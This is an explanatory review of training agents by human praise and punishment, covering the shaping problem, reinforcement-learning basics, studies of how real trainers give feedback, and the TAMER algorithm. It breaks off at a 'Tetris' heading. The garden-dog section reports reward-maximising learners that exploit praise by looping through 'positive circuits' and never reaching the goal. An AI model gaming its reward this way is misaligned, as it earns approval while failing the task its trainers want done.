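# Learning from human praise and punishment: evaluative feedback as a training signal and why it converges slowly

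## What does it mean to train an agent by praise and punishment?

Training by evaluative feedback is a way to teach a computer program or robot a behaviour without programming or demonstrating it. A person, the trainer, watches the learner, called an agent, and signals approval or disapproval of what it does. The agent adjusts its behaviour accordingly. These signals are called evaluative feedback because they indicate how good or bad the recent behaviour was, but not what the agent should have done instead. The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) describes systems that took such signals from buttons, speech, gestures and recordings of the trainer's brain activity.

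A training session can be very simple. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) asked people to teach a simulated robot to cross a maze of 30 squares. The robot moved about every 800 milliseconds, and the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. The trainer pressed one key to send +1 to the learning program and another to send −1. The experimenters didn't tell trainers these values, only that faster pressing meant stronger feedback and that the robot could handle small delays.

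Training by praise and punishment is appealing because the trainer needs neither programming skill nor the ability to steer the robot. The difficulty lies with the agent, which must infer the task from occasional key presses rather than from a precise definition.

### The shaping problem

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, defined this difficulty as the shaping problem. An agent passes through a sequence of states s₁, s₂, … and must choose an action in each. A trainer watches and understands the measure by which the agent's performance will eventually be judged. The trainer occasionally sends a positive or negative number, h₁, h₂, …, that correlates with the trainer's assessment of what the agent has just done. The problem is how the agent can learn the best possible policy, meaning the best rule for choosing an action in each state, from this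 input alone.

Under that definition, the signals are *occasional*, so most actions get no response, and silence might mean that the trainer is content, undecided or away. The signals also only *correlate* with the trainer's assessment, so a +1 in the tenth minute may not mean the same thing as a +1 in the first.

The definition also leaves out the task reward, a programmed numerical reward for success that most learning agents have. Knox and Stone removed it so that the trainer alone would determine what counts as good behaviour. The agent therefore never observes what it will be judged on. In their later paper, they separated the *task objective*, which is what the trainer wants, from the *learning objective*, which is the quantity the agent's algorithm is designed to maximise. An agent can do very well on the learning objective and still perform the task badly.

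### Reinforcement learning in a corridor

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error to obtain reward. For example, an agent might start in cell 1 of a five-cell corridor, with cell 5 as its goal. It can move left or right, and moving left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. A trainer has a +1 key and a −1 key but does not use them yet. Instead, a program gives the agent a task reward of 1 for entering cell 5 and 0 for every other step.

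The *state* is the cell the agent is in. A *policy*, written π, gives the action for each state, or the probability of each action: "always go right" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". The *return* is the sum of future rewards, with later ones weighted less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the *discount factor*, is a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 0 the agent values only the next reward, and at γ = 1 it values distant rewards as much as immediate ones. With γ = 0.9, the direct path from cell 1 earns rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.9³, or 0.729.

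Value functions predict return. V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Under "always go right", V is 0.729 in cell 1, 0.81 in cell 2, 0.9 in cell 3 and 1 in cell 4. In cell 2, Q is 0.81 for going right and about 0.66 for going left, because a step left delays the reward by two steps.

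The *advantage* of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than what the current policy would do on average in that state. It depends on the policy as well as on the action. Going right in cell 2 has an advantage of about 0.09 for an agent that tosses a coin at every step, but exactly 0 for an agent that always goes right, since that agent would have gone right anyway.

The agent starts without any of these values and has to estimate them from experience. This requires it to *explore* by trying actions whose values are still unknown. Exploration competes with using what the agent has already learned. When a reward arrives, the agent must also work out which earlier actions deserve credit for it, a problem called *credit assignment*.

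Both problems are worst when the task reward is sparse. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review, lists sparse and delayed rewards among the main obstacles to efficient learning. In checkers, the usual example, the reward is 0 on every move until the game ends. The corridor has the same reward structure. An agent that chooses at random needs 20 steps on average to first reach cell 5, although the shortest path takes four. In a corridor of 50 cells the average is 2,450 steps, and every reward before the last step is 0, so until then the agent learns nothing about which way to go.

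Learning is still slow after the agent first succeeds. In one-step Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the agent corrects its estimate of Q(s, a) after each step, using the reward it received and its best estimate for the next state. On the first successful run, only the estimate for going right in cell 4 changes, because only that step led to a reward. If the agent then always takes the action with the highest estimate and breaks ties at random, the reward's effect spreads back one cell per run and reaches cell 1 on the fourth.

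The corridor is a mild case, because a random step is as likely to lead towards the goal as away from it. Whitehead (1991) analysed an idealised class of state spaces in which every action can be undone and reward comes only at the goal. If random actions lead away from the goal more often than towards it, the expected search time grows at least exponentially with the greatest distance to the goal. Even with 55 per cent of actions leading away and 45 per cent towards, the search quickly becomes unmanageable as that distance increases. Whitehead thought many interesting problems were probably of this kind, and gave the example of a robot trying to build an engine by fitting parts together at random.

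Whitehead also proposed a remedy, an "external critic" who watches the learner and rewards or punishes its latest action. He proved that with such a critic the search time grows at most linearly with the number of states. The bound is inversely proportional to how often the critic responds, so a critic who comments on one step in ten raises it tenfold, but it remains linear. This is a strong argument for putting a person in the loop, but the proof assumes a critic who approves of optimal actions, disapproves of all others, and never makes a mistake. Whether people behave that way has to be tested empirically.

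Once the trainer in the corridor starts giving feedback, one correct press in each of the first four cells would settle the whole policy. The press could be +1 for a step right or −1 for a step left, since right is then the only alternative. Credit assignment also gets easier, because the trainer responds to something that happened a moment ago, but the problem remains. In Knox and Stone's maze, the robot moved every 800 milliseconds, so a press that came one second late landed on the wrong move.

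### Other things a person could do instead

Evaluative feedback is one kind of input a person can give an agent. The main alternatives differ in how much information they provide and in what the person must be able to do.

| Input | In the corridor | What it conveys to the agent | What it asks of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | −1 after a step left in cell 2 | How good the recent behaviour was | To watch and judge |
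| Comparison | "The second run was better than the first" | Which of two pieces of behaviour is better | To watch both and choose |
| Correction | "You should have gone right there" | That an action was wrong, and what to do instead | To judge, and to think of a better action |
| Advice | "Always go right" | What to do, now or under a stated condition | To put the task into words or rules |
| Demonstration | Steering the agent from cell 1 to cell 5 | A whole sequence of actions | To perform the task |

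Najar and Chetouani arrange such inputs along a spectrum from exploration to control. Towards the control end, the signal carries more information about the right policy, and the person does more of the work. Evaluative feedback sits near the exploration end. A −1 rules out one action, which settles the choice in a corridor with two actions but helps much less when a robot has twenty. A +1 shows that an action was good, but the agent must happen to try that action before anyone can praise it.

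*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats each input as a choice from a set of options, which makes the contrast more exact. A person who gives a rating picks a number for a fixed piece of behaviour. A person who compares picks one of two pieces of behaviour, and a person who demonstrates picks one from everything the agent could do. The corridor has 16 possible four-step sequences, so a demonstration that picks one of them gives up to four bits of information, while a single choice between the two keys gives at most one.

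Comparisons are the form of feedback closest to praise. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, class them as evaluative too, because the person still only judges what the agent did. But a comparison only ranks one run against another, so both may be very bad. Corrections are different because, as Metz and colleagues point out, the person has to imagine behaviour that never took place.

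Praise and punishment carry the least information of these training signals, but Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) argued for them in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* because everyone can criticise a performance, even without the expertise to do the task. Someone who could not fly a simulated helicopter can still see that it is flying badly. They also argued that advice was impractical because software could not understand ordinary language, but language models have since largely removed that objection. A better argument against relying on advice is that a trainer may know that the agent did badly without being able to work out why. Criticising may plausibly be less tiring than demonstrating, but Knox and Stone still labelled that claim speculation in 2014.

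### Two meanings of "shaping"

The word "shaping" causes a fair amount of confusion in this literature, because it has come to mean two things.

The older meaning of shaping comes from animal training, where the psychologist B. F. Skinner developed the technique. The trainer shapes an animal by rewarding successive approximations of the desired behaviour. In the corridor, a trainer using this technique would at first praise any step to the right. Once those steps became common, the trainer would withhold praise until the agent reached cell 3, and later until it reached the goal. Knox and Stone use the word in this tradition. Earlier experiments in clicker training robotic and simulated dogs also belong to it.

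In machine learning, "shaping" usually means *reward shaping*, which adds an extra signal F to the task reward R to speed up learning. The agent trains on R + F, but its designers still judge it by R alone. The extra signal doesn't have to come from a person. For example, a programmer could give the corridor agent a bonus of 0.1 for each step to the right, on top of the 1 for reaching the goal. A well-known theorem identifies which bonuses are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. The shaping problem as Knox and Stone posed it has no task reward R to add a signal to.

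The two meanings overlap when a designer has a task reward and adds a trainer's key presses to it. They differ in whether the standard for reward changes over time. Skinner's trainer raises the standard as the pupil improves, so a step that earned praise at first later earns nothing, while the corridor bonus stays fixed at 0.1.

### Four ways to read a press

Suppose the agent steps right from cell 2 to cell 3 and the trainer presses +1. How the agent should use this signal depends on how its designer interprets the press.

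The press could be *a reward to accumulate*. It then serves as the task reward, and the agent looks for behaviour that earns as many presses as possible over time. This is the obvious interpretation for anyone with a background in reinforcement learning, and several early systems fed human signals directly into standard algorithms.

The feedback could be *a label to predict*. On this view, the trainer has already considered the consequences of the action, so the agent doesn't have to. The agent learns what number this person tends to give each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest prediction. This amounts to setting γ to 0. TAMER, the method Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, is based on this view.

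Or the press could indicate *improvement*, meaning that the step was better than what the agent usually does in cell 2. The feedback would then resemble an advantage and should fade as the agent gets better. MacGlashan and colleagues take this view in their COACH algorithm, and Bahrpeyma agrees.

Finally, the number could be *evidence about the right action* from a trainer who sometimes errs. The agent then uses only the number's sign and ignores its size. Suppose the trainer presses the correct key nine times in ten, and the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that moving right is correct in cell 2. One +1 raises that probability to 0.9, and a second, independent +1 raises it to about 0.99.

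As long as the trainer keeps pressing keys, all four readings favour going right in cell 2. They differ once the trainer is satisfied and stops pressing. An agent that accumulates reward and counts silence as 0 stops receiving reward, so it lowers the value of the behaviour the trainer liked. An agent that predicts labels can ignore the silence and keep its current predictions. If presses measure improvement, a competent agent should expect silence and has nothing to change. If presses are evidence, the probability stays at 0.99, unless the designer has decided that this trainer's silence counts as approval.

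## How do people actually give praise and punishment to a learning agent?

Whitehead's proof assumed a critic who never makes a mistake, and the early systems that treated human signals as ordinary reward relied on a similar assumption about real trainers. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) tested that assumption by watching what people did when they controlled the reward.

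### Teaching a robot to bake a cake

Eighteen participants trained Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each. Sophie used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.75. A disaster, such as putting the eggs in the oven, gave a programmed reward of −1 and restarted the task.

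Trainers dragged a bar up with the mouse for praise or down for punishment, which sent a number between −1 and 1. They could also click on an object to show that the feedback was about it. The learning program ignored these clicks and treated every signal as a reward for the whole situation. The researchers included the option only to learn what people were trying to communicate. Participants trained Sophie for as long as they liked and earned $5 to $10, depending on how well Sophie then baked alone. All but one participant succeeded.

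The instructions described the signals as feedback, yet many participants used them as guidance about what to do next. Eight people attached fewer than half of their object-specific signals to the last object Sophie had used. Careless clicking could have explained this, so the researchers also looked at praise for an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie stood facing it. Sophie had done nothing useful with the object yet, so the praise only makes sense as a hint to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 participants gave such hints. In interviews, many said they had been pointing out the next object to use.

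Q-learning cannot treat praise as a hint about what to do next. It credits the praise to whatever Sophie just did, which may have been a pointless turn towards the shelf. Methods that correct for slow human reactions don't help either, because they credit the praise to an earlier action, and the hint refers to one that Sophie hasn't taken yet.

### More praise than punishment

On average, 69.8 per cent of the signals in Sophie's Kitchen were positive. Sophie's improvement during training doesn't fully explain this, because most participants (16 of 18, according to Knox and Stone) already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still behaving more or less at random.

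Thomaz and colleagues offered two explanations. People may treat the robot as a pupil who needs encouragement, and several participants said they expected it to learn better from praise. Alternatively, punishment may have seemed useless to trainers because a Q-learning agent shows no immediate reaction to it.

The bias also appeared in other tasks. Knox and Stone pooled two of their earlier experiments, in which 27 people trained agents to play Tetris and 19 trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley. Forty-five of the 46 trainers gave more praise than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave more praise than punishment, though many of those agents averaged less than one line.

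But this bias toward praise varied with the agent being trained. Knox and Stone also varied the discount factor of the agent in their maze. At γ = 0, where the agent reacts only to immediate approval, all ten trainers gave more praise than punishment. At 0.7, five of eight did. At 0.99 and 1, most of the 14 trainers gave more punishment than praise. The agents with high discount factors also performed worse, so there was more to punish, but at least some trainers were adapting to what seemed to work. One, whose agent had a discount factor of 0.9, reported that it hardly responded to praise: "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

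### Incentives or messages?

Praise for an empty bowl works well enough as a message, though it makes little sense as a reward for past behaviour. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked whether people use feedback as messages more generally. People who use feedback as *reinforcement* set up incentives for a learner that tries to maximise reward. People who use it as *communication* mark actions as right or wrong and expect the learner to work out what they want.

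The two hypotheses predict the same feedback when there is only one choice to teach. To tell them apart, Ho and colleagues used a garden laid out as a three-by-three grid. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner and should follow a path to a house in the top right, going up twice and right twice. The other four squares are flowerbeds.

Suppose a trainer gives +0.5 for every correct step and −0.5 for every wrong one. The dog goes up twice and right once along the path, down through two flowerbeds, then left to where it started. The trainer praises the three steps along the path and the step out of the flowerbeds, and scolds the dog for the other two steps, so the total is +1. A learner that treats the signals as messages will still learn the route to the house, but one that maximises reward does better by repeating the loop and may never enter the house. Such a loop is called a *positive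 circuit*. A trainer designing incentives could avoid it by praising only arrival at the house or by punishing the detour more heavily.

In the first experiment, 39 people responded to all 24 possible moves in the garden, each made by a different dog. Their scale ran from a mild electric shock at −1, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats at +1. Thirty-six of the 39 created at least one positive circuit. The loop just described earned 1.20 on average. Thirty-five participants said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all, so they did not think dogs were too short-sighted to care about the total.

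These participants used reward and punishment about equally, with a mean response of −0.03, whereas the trainers in Sophie's Kitchen favored reward. The participants saw every possible move once, including all the bad ones, and had to respond each time. Trainers who watch a live agent see only the moves it makes, and they can choose not to respond to a mistake. Either difference could explain why the positive bias disappeared.

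Fifteen people praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the communication hypothesis predicted, but another 16 praised almost any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house. Eleven of those 16 had mentioned the house when they described the task beforehand, so most had understood the goal. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson. This feedback is even worse for a reward-maximising dog, which can earn praise by walking back and forth.

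People may have used feedback to communicate because the scale included scolding and praise, which are messages by nature. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people, half using a scale with only physical consequences (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and half using one with only verbal consequences. Positive circuits appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of the 40 with the verbal scale.

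Three further experiments, each with 180 people, put the reinforcement hypothesis to a harder test by checking whether trainers correct their feedback when a learner exploits it. Participants trained learners that actually responded to them. Some learners maximised reward, and others treated feedback as evidence about the behaviour the trainer wanted. Participants could teach both kinds to stay on the path, but were far more successful at getting the second kind into the house. They did not reduce their praise more for the learners that exploited it. In one experiment the learner was portrayed as a four-year-old boy instead of a dog, and the result was the same. The task was possible, since a simulated trainer that rewarded the goal and punished detours eventually taught every type of learner.

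This is strong evidence that ordinary human feedback does not suit a reward-maximising learner, but weaker evidence about what people intend. Someone could try to set up incentives and do it badly, and participants had at most 100 steps to notice and repair a circuit. *Punishment* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues) gives some independent support to the case for communication. It found that people expect a punishment that conveys disapproval but leaves the offender no worse off to work as well as one that does leave them worse off.

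### Does feedback taper off?

In a study by Thomaz and colleagues, participants sent an average of 0.77 feedback signals per action. The ratio rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected feedback to decline during the session. By the third quarter, many participants were sending about one signal per action or more.

Their expectation came from Cobot, an earlier agent that Isbell, Shelton and colleagues released into LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, and described in *Cobot*. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users, raising a topic of conversation, commenting on the mood of the room or starting a word game called a roll call. It could also stay silent. Users could reward or punish Cobot with explicit commands, and it counted gestures such as a hug or a spank as weaker signals. It learned a separate set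 of preferences for each user and combined the preferences of whoever was present.

Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, roughly one for every 20 actions. Most users soon lost interest, and 218 of them gave feedback 20 times or fewer, while one user, User M, gave it 594 times.

The average reward per action fell over those five months, and so did the total amount of praise and punishment. Growing disapproval therefore doesn't fully explain the lower reward, although in most reinforcement learning experiments a falling reward would mean that the agent was getting worse. Isbell and colleagues gave two reasons. Users valued novelty, so an action that amused them in May could irritate them by August. Users whose preferences stayed the same also stopped commenting once Cobot behaved as they wished.

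Their best evidence for the second reason came from two dedicated trainers. User M liked roll calls, and Cobot learned to choose them for that user with probability 0.99. User S preferred social commentary, which Cobot learned to choose with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 by chance. Both users gave less feedback over time, even though Cobot had learned what they liked.

Other experiments also found that feedback declined over time. Li, Hung and colleagues, in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, let people train a Tetris agent over seven days in 2013. Feedback declined partly because people quit. All 16 trainers who used the ordinary interface had stopped by the time their agents had placed about 2,800 pieces.

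Ho and colleagues found that praise weakened but did not disappear. They showed 41 people a single dog that improved over several game days, whatever feedback it received, and then followed the path perfectly for seven days. Praise for correct steps before the final one declined steadily, but on day 12 it was still about 0.43, where 0.5 meant ordinary praise. By then, the total feedback for the loop through the flowerbeds was no longer clearly above zero. In a shorter version with two perfect days, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, found that 24 of 37 people still gave feedback that made the loop's total positive. They suggested that some teachers were trying to "wean" the dog off rewards.

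Fatigue is a plausible explanation for Cobot's users and the Tetris trainers, who trained over long periods. It fits the dog experiments less well, because the program prompted trainers for a response after every step, although leaving the slider at "doing nothing" took slightly less effort. Satisfaction fits the dog experiments and Users M and S. Neither explanation accounts for the rise in feedback in Sophie's Kitchen, where the agent was also improving.

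Trainers may give more or less feedback because their beliefs about the learner have changed. Sophie's trainers told the researchers that at some point they had realised their feedback was helping, even though the robot showed no immediate response, and after that they gave more of it. Many of the same people stopped attaching feedback to particular objects once they noticed that this made no difference. Isbell and colleagues had designed Cobot to learn quickly because they expected users to lose interest if training had no visible effect.

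The reports may therefore describe different stages of training, with feedback increasing while people discover that it works and decreasing once the agent no longer seems to need it. Sophie's trainers ended their sessions when they thought they had done enough, and the published trend leaves out the last quarter, so any decline may have come too late to appear in it. This account is plausible, but none of these studies tested the explanations against one another. MacGlashan and colleagues used a separate virtual-dog experiment to test whether feedback on the same action depends on how the learner has been behaving.

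### Changing what the trainer sees

If trainers respond to what they believe about the learner, a designer can try to influence them by showing them more about it. Li and colleagues did this with their Tetris agent, assigning 51 people to three versions of the training screen. Sixteen saw only the game, 16 also saw a bar chart of the lines cleared in each game, and 19 saw a bar chart of the agent's uncertainty about its moves.

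The uncertainty measure was crude. It compared the current board with the three most similar boards on which the trainer had already given feedback:

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.3d₂ + 0.15d₃

Here d₁ is the distance to the most similar board, d₂ to the next and d₃ to the third. The agent therefore counted as uncertain when its current board was far from any the trainer had commented on.

Both charts kept people training for longer. The performance chart produced 165 per cent more feedback than the plain screen, and the uncertainty chart 390 per cent more, nearly five times as much. Yet the agents whose trainers saw the uncertainty chart ended up clearing the fewest lines:

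| What the trainer saw | Extra feedback | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|
| Game only | – | 927 |
| Performance chart | 165% | 1,242 |
| Uncertainty chart | 390% | 645 |

The differences in lines cleared were not statistically significant, so the uncertainty chart may not have made the agents worse. Still, it is surprising that almost five times as much feedback produced no detectable improvement.

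Li and colleagues explain the result with a management saying, "you get what you measure." People who saw their agent's score tried to raise it, while people who saw an uncertainty bar tried to shrink it. The bar's formula makes this plausible, because pressing either key adds the current board to the boards with feedback, so the bar drops whether the press was right or wrong. The group that saw the bar also spread its feedback over a wider range of boards, including badly stacked ones from which the agent probably had little to learn. Within this group, the more selective trainers had better agents.

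In an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues describe, the agent deliberately made worse moves when its trainer stopped giving feedback. These trainers also gave feedback more often, but their agents again performed worse, so the number of key presses is evidently a poor measure of a training interface.

### Asking for feedback or waiting for it

A designer can also get more feedback by asking for it. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) compared requested feedback with feedback that people volunteered. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and sorted crates in a simulated workshop for up to 15 minutes. A humanoid robot brought and removed the crates, sometimes crossing the paths of two other robots.

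Participants used a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to rate whether the robot kept enough distance from others. The 23 people in the user-initiated group could open the rating window whenever they wanted. For the 21 people in the system-initiated group, the window appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. The researchers excluded four other participants who never gave feedback. After the session, everyone filled in questionnaires on how safe and in control they had felt and how demanding the work had been.

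The prompts produced more feedback, an average of 9.2 ratings per person against 5.2, without measurably increasing mental workload. But 93 per cent of the prompted ratings were positive, compared with 78 per cent of the unprompted ones, and the prompted ratings were almost unrelated to how safe people had felt. For each additional unit of perceived safety on the study's standardised scale, the odds of a thumbs-up rose by a factor of about 2.9 in the unprompted group and only about 1.07 in the prompted group. The difference between these two effects was 1.0 in log-odds, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.13 to 1.9, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

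Coroiu and colleagues also suggest that unprompted ratings were more sensitive to physical danger, which they measured by how soon the robot would have hit someone on its current course. But in their estimates, as danger to the participant rose, a thumbs-up became slightly less likely in the prompted group and hardly changed in the unprompted group. The interval for this difference includes zero, so the data don't establish which group was more sensitive.

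The particular prompts may also partly explain the advantage of unprompted feedback. They appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, when people may have been inclined to approve. The robots also stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so the distance was arguably always "sufficient", even for a participant who felt uncomfortable. Asking about comfort straight after a near miss might have produced quite different answers. Because no robot learned from the ratings, the experiment does not show whether five ratings at moments people chose would train a robot better than nine at moments the system chose.

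## How does TAMER learn what the trainer approves of?

Ho and colleagues found that people tend to mark single actions as right or wrong, and that a learner that adds up these marks can end up walking in circles. Knox and Stone (2008) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which avoids this problem by not adding up the marks. A TAMER agent learns to predict how much approval each available action would get from its trainer, then takes the action with the highest prediction.

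### Why a press can serve as a label

When a checkers program loses on move 60, any of the 60 moves may have caused the loss, but a person watching the game can object much earlier. Knox and colleagues give the example of a trainer who punishes a move that loses no pieces, because the trainer knows it will lead to poor results later.

That trainer has already done the hard part of credit assignment. The argument for TAMER assumes that people consider an action's long-term effects when they judge it, and that they give their verdict shortly after seeing it. If so, each press labels a recent state and action, and the agent can use *supervised learning*, which is learning to predict labels from examples, such as estimating a house's price from past sales.

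The agent then no longer needs to estimate returns. Knox and Stone pointed out in 2014 that supervised learning also has a larger set of established methods, including methods for choosing between models.

Knox and colleagues called the argument a conjecture and offered the Tetris results as support. The argument depends heavily on the trainer's foresight, because a trainer who misjudges where an action leads will label it wrongly, and the agent has no other information to detect the mistake.

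### One press at a time

Let H(s, a) be the approval the trainer would give for action a in state s, and let Ĥ(s, a) be the agent's prediction of it. In the version that Knox and Stone set out in 2009, the agent repeats this loop at every step:

1. Add up the presses since the previous step and call the sum h.
2. If h is not 0, calculate the error h − Ĥ(s, a) for the action just taken, and move the prediction part of the way towards h.
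3. If h is 0, leave the predictions alone.
4. Observe the new state and take the action with the highest predicted approval.

For a small task, the agent can keep its predictions in a table, and the update in step 2 is

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α[h − Ĥ(s, a)]

The number α is the *step size*, the fraction of the error that each update corrects.

Suppose the corridor agent starts with every prediction at 0 and a step size of 0.2. In cell 2 it happens to go right, and the trainer presses +1. The error is 1, so the prediction for going right rises from 0 to 0.2. The prediction for going left is still 0, so the agent will now go right whenever it is in cell 2.

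A second +1 would raise the prediction to 0.36 and a third to 0.488. The prediction would need 21 presses to get within 0.01 of the trainer's actual value of 1, but the last 20 would not change what the agent does. The agent therefore learns the whole route from one press in each of the first four cells, while the Q-learning agent needed four successful runs.

The predictions can be this inaccurate because the agent uses them only to compare actions. Knox and Stone state the condition as

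Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) if and only if H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂)

If this holds for every pair of actions in a state, the agent chooses the action that the trainer would rate highest. It doesn't matter how predictions in cell 2 compare with those in cell 3. This may be why Knox and colleagues got no appreciable learning from a model that predicted approval from the state alone. With such a model, the trainer's presses would have to rank all the states correctly, which is hard even in a fairly small task.

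### Silence and exploration

The agent makes no update when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may be satisfied or may have looked away. In Knox and Stone's 2014 maze experiments, however, a TAMER agent updated at every step and treated a step without feedback as a label of 0. If the predictions are stored in a table, this shrinks the prediction for a praised action each time the agent takes it without feedback, so a later mistake by the trainer can more easily push it below the prediction for another action. After three presses of +1, the prediction for going right in cell 2 is 0.488, and one mistaken −1 would lower it only to about 0.19. Four silent visits would first lower it to 0.2, and the same mistake would then take it to −0.04, below the prediction for going left, which the agent hasn't tried.

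Most reinforcement learning algorithms explore by making some random moves. Knox and Stone found that TAMER, which always picks the action with the highest prediction, could usually do without them because punishment also leads the agent to try other actions. If the agent's first move in cell 2 is to the left and the trainer presses −1, the prediction for left falls to −0.2. The prediction for right is still 0, so the agent tries right next time.

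This works only if the trainer knows that a better action is available. If a robot has twenty actions and the fourth one it tries is passable and earns a +1, it will keep repeating that action and leave the other sixteen untried until the trainer starts punishing the action they just praised. Knox and Stone accepted that the agent would need another way to explore if the trainer did not know about some actions or could not tell how good they were.

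TAMER takes very little code. In a supplement to the 2009 paper, Knox and Stone explain how to convert Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm related to Q-learning, into TAMER. The programmer sets the discount factor to 0, turns off random exploration, replaces the task reward with the trainer's signal, skips the update when that signal is 0, and removes the mechanism that passes credit back to earlier steps. Knox and Stone also suggest considering a smaller step size, of 0.01 or less.

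### Generalising from a few presses

In Tetris, the agent has to apply what it learns from one board to others. The board has 200 squares and more than 2²⁰⁰ possible states, so the agent will hardly ever see the same state twice, and a table with a separate entry for each state is no use.

Knox and Stone's Tetris agent described the board with 22 numbers, called *features*. They included the height of each column, the difference in height between neighbouring columns, and the number of holes, meaning empty squares with a block somewhere above them. The agent represented each possible placement of a piece by how much it would change these features, and predicted approval with a weighted sum:

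Ĥ = w₁Δf₁ + w₂Δf₂ + … + w₂₂Δf₂₂

Here Δf₁ is the change in the first feature and w₁ is its weight. All weights started at 0. After a press, the agent changed each weight by the product of the step size, the error, and the change in that weight's feature.

Suppose a piece leaves a hole and the trainer presses −1. The weight on holes becomes negative, so the agent now predicts less approval for any placement that creates a hole, on any board. This is how a few minutes of key presses can affect play on boards the trainer has never seen. But the same piece probably also made a column taller, and the press lowers the weight on that too. The agent can learn which of the two the trainer disliked only from further presses on placements that did one and not the other.

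The designer's choice of features therefore limits what a trainer can teach. A trainer cannot teach the agent to respond to a pattern that none of the 22 numbers captures, however much feedback they give.

Knox and colleagues also expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, as animal trainers do, so they recommended learning methods that can follow a changing target. Updating the weights after each press does this because recent presses count for more than old ones, but it also makes the agent forget some of what it learned earlier.

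### Which action was the press about?

Tetris pieces land slowly enough for people to judge each placement. The program applied any key press made while a piece was falling to the placement of the previous piece. Knox and Stone thought this method would work with several seconds between actions, but not with several actions per second. In a fast task, the agent has usually acted again by the time the trainer presses the key.

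In 2008, Knox and Stone suggested using *eligibility traces* for fast tasks. These would apply the feedback to all earlier actions, giving older actions less weight. The latest action would therefore get the most credit, even though the trainer has had the least time to see it. Their 2009 method instead accounts for how long people take to react. It models the delay between an action and the trainer's feedback as a probability distribution, and gives each recent step a share of the credit equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to it.

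Suppose steps last 150 milliseconds and the delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, the values Knox and Stone used for Mountain Car. If a press arrives just as a step ends, the four latest steps share the credit as follows:

| When the step took place | Part that falls between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds ago | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds ago | None | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds ago | 0.10 seconds | 0.25 |
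| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds ago | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds ago | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |

Each share is the overlap divided by 0.4 seconds, the width of the range, and the shares add up to 1. The latest step gets no share because nobody reacts that fast.

The agent then averages the features of these steps, weighted by their shares, and updates its model as if the trainer had judged this average. With a table of predictions at 0, a step size of 0.2 and a different state at each step, one +1 raises the prediction for the second-latest step by 0.05 and for each of the two before it by 0.075. If the trainer meant only one of them, the other two get praise by mistake. Knox and Stone expected such errors to do little harm, and repetition should help because the trainer will usually punish a wrongly praised bad action later.

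Later versions split the credit from each press among the labels of separate steps. A +1 adds 0.25 to the label of one step and 0.375 to the label of each of two others. The agent learns from a step once that step is too old to receive more credit. Two presses in quick succession add up, so trainers can show strong approval by pressing faster.

The range of delays has always been partly a guess. Knox and colleagues based theirs on a 1984 study by the psychologist William Hockley, who timed people as they searched a display and pressed a button. They proposed a smooth curve that rises quickly and tails off slowly, and suggested fitting it to each trainer with a short reaction test. The experiments used simpler flat ranges, from 0.15 to 0.4 seconds in the maze and from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds on a robot. The exact choice may not matter much. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026), which uses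 feedback to adjust what an agent learns from recorded demonstrations, compared credit windows of 300, 600 and 1,000 milliseconds. The success rates were 0.69, 0.71 and 0.76 respectively, but results varied so much between runs that these differences mean little.

None of these distributions covers feedback about the future. Most of Sophie's trainers praised objects the robot had not used yet, and Knox and colleagues describe an owner who shouts "No!" at a dog that is only staring at a cupcake. They saw no obvious way to divide credit between past and intended actions. In the Mountain Car experiment, the instructions asked people not to give feedback on anything that hadn't happened yet.

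### Tetris

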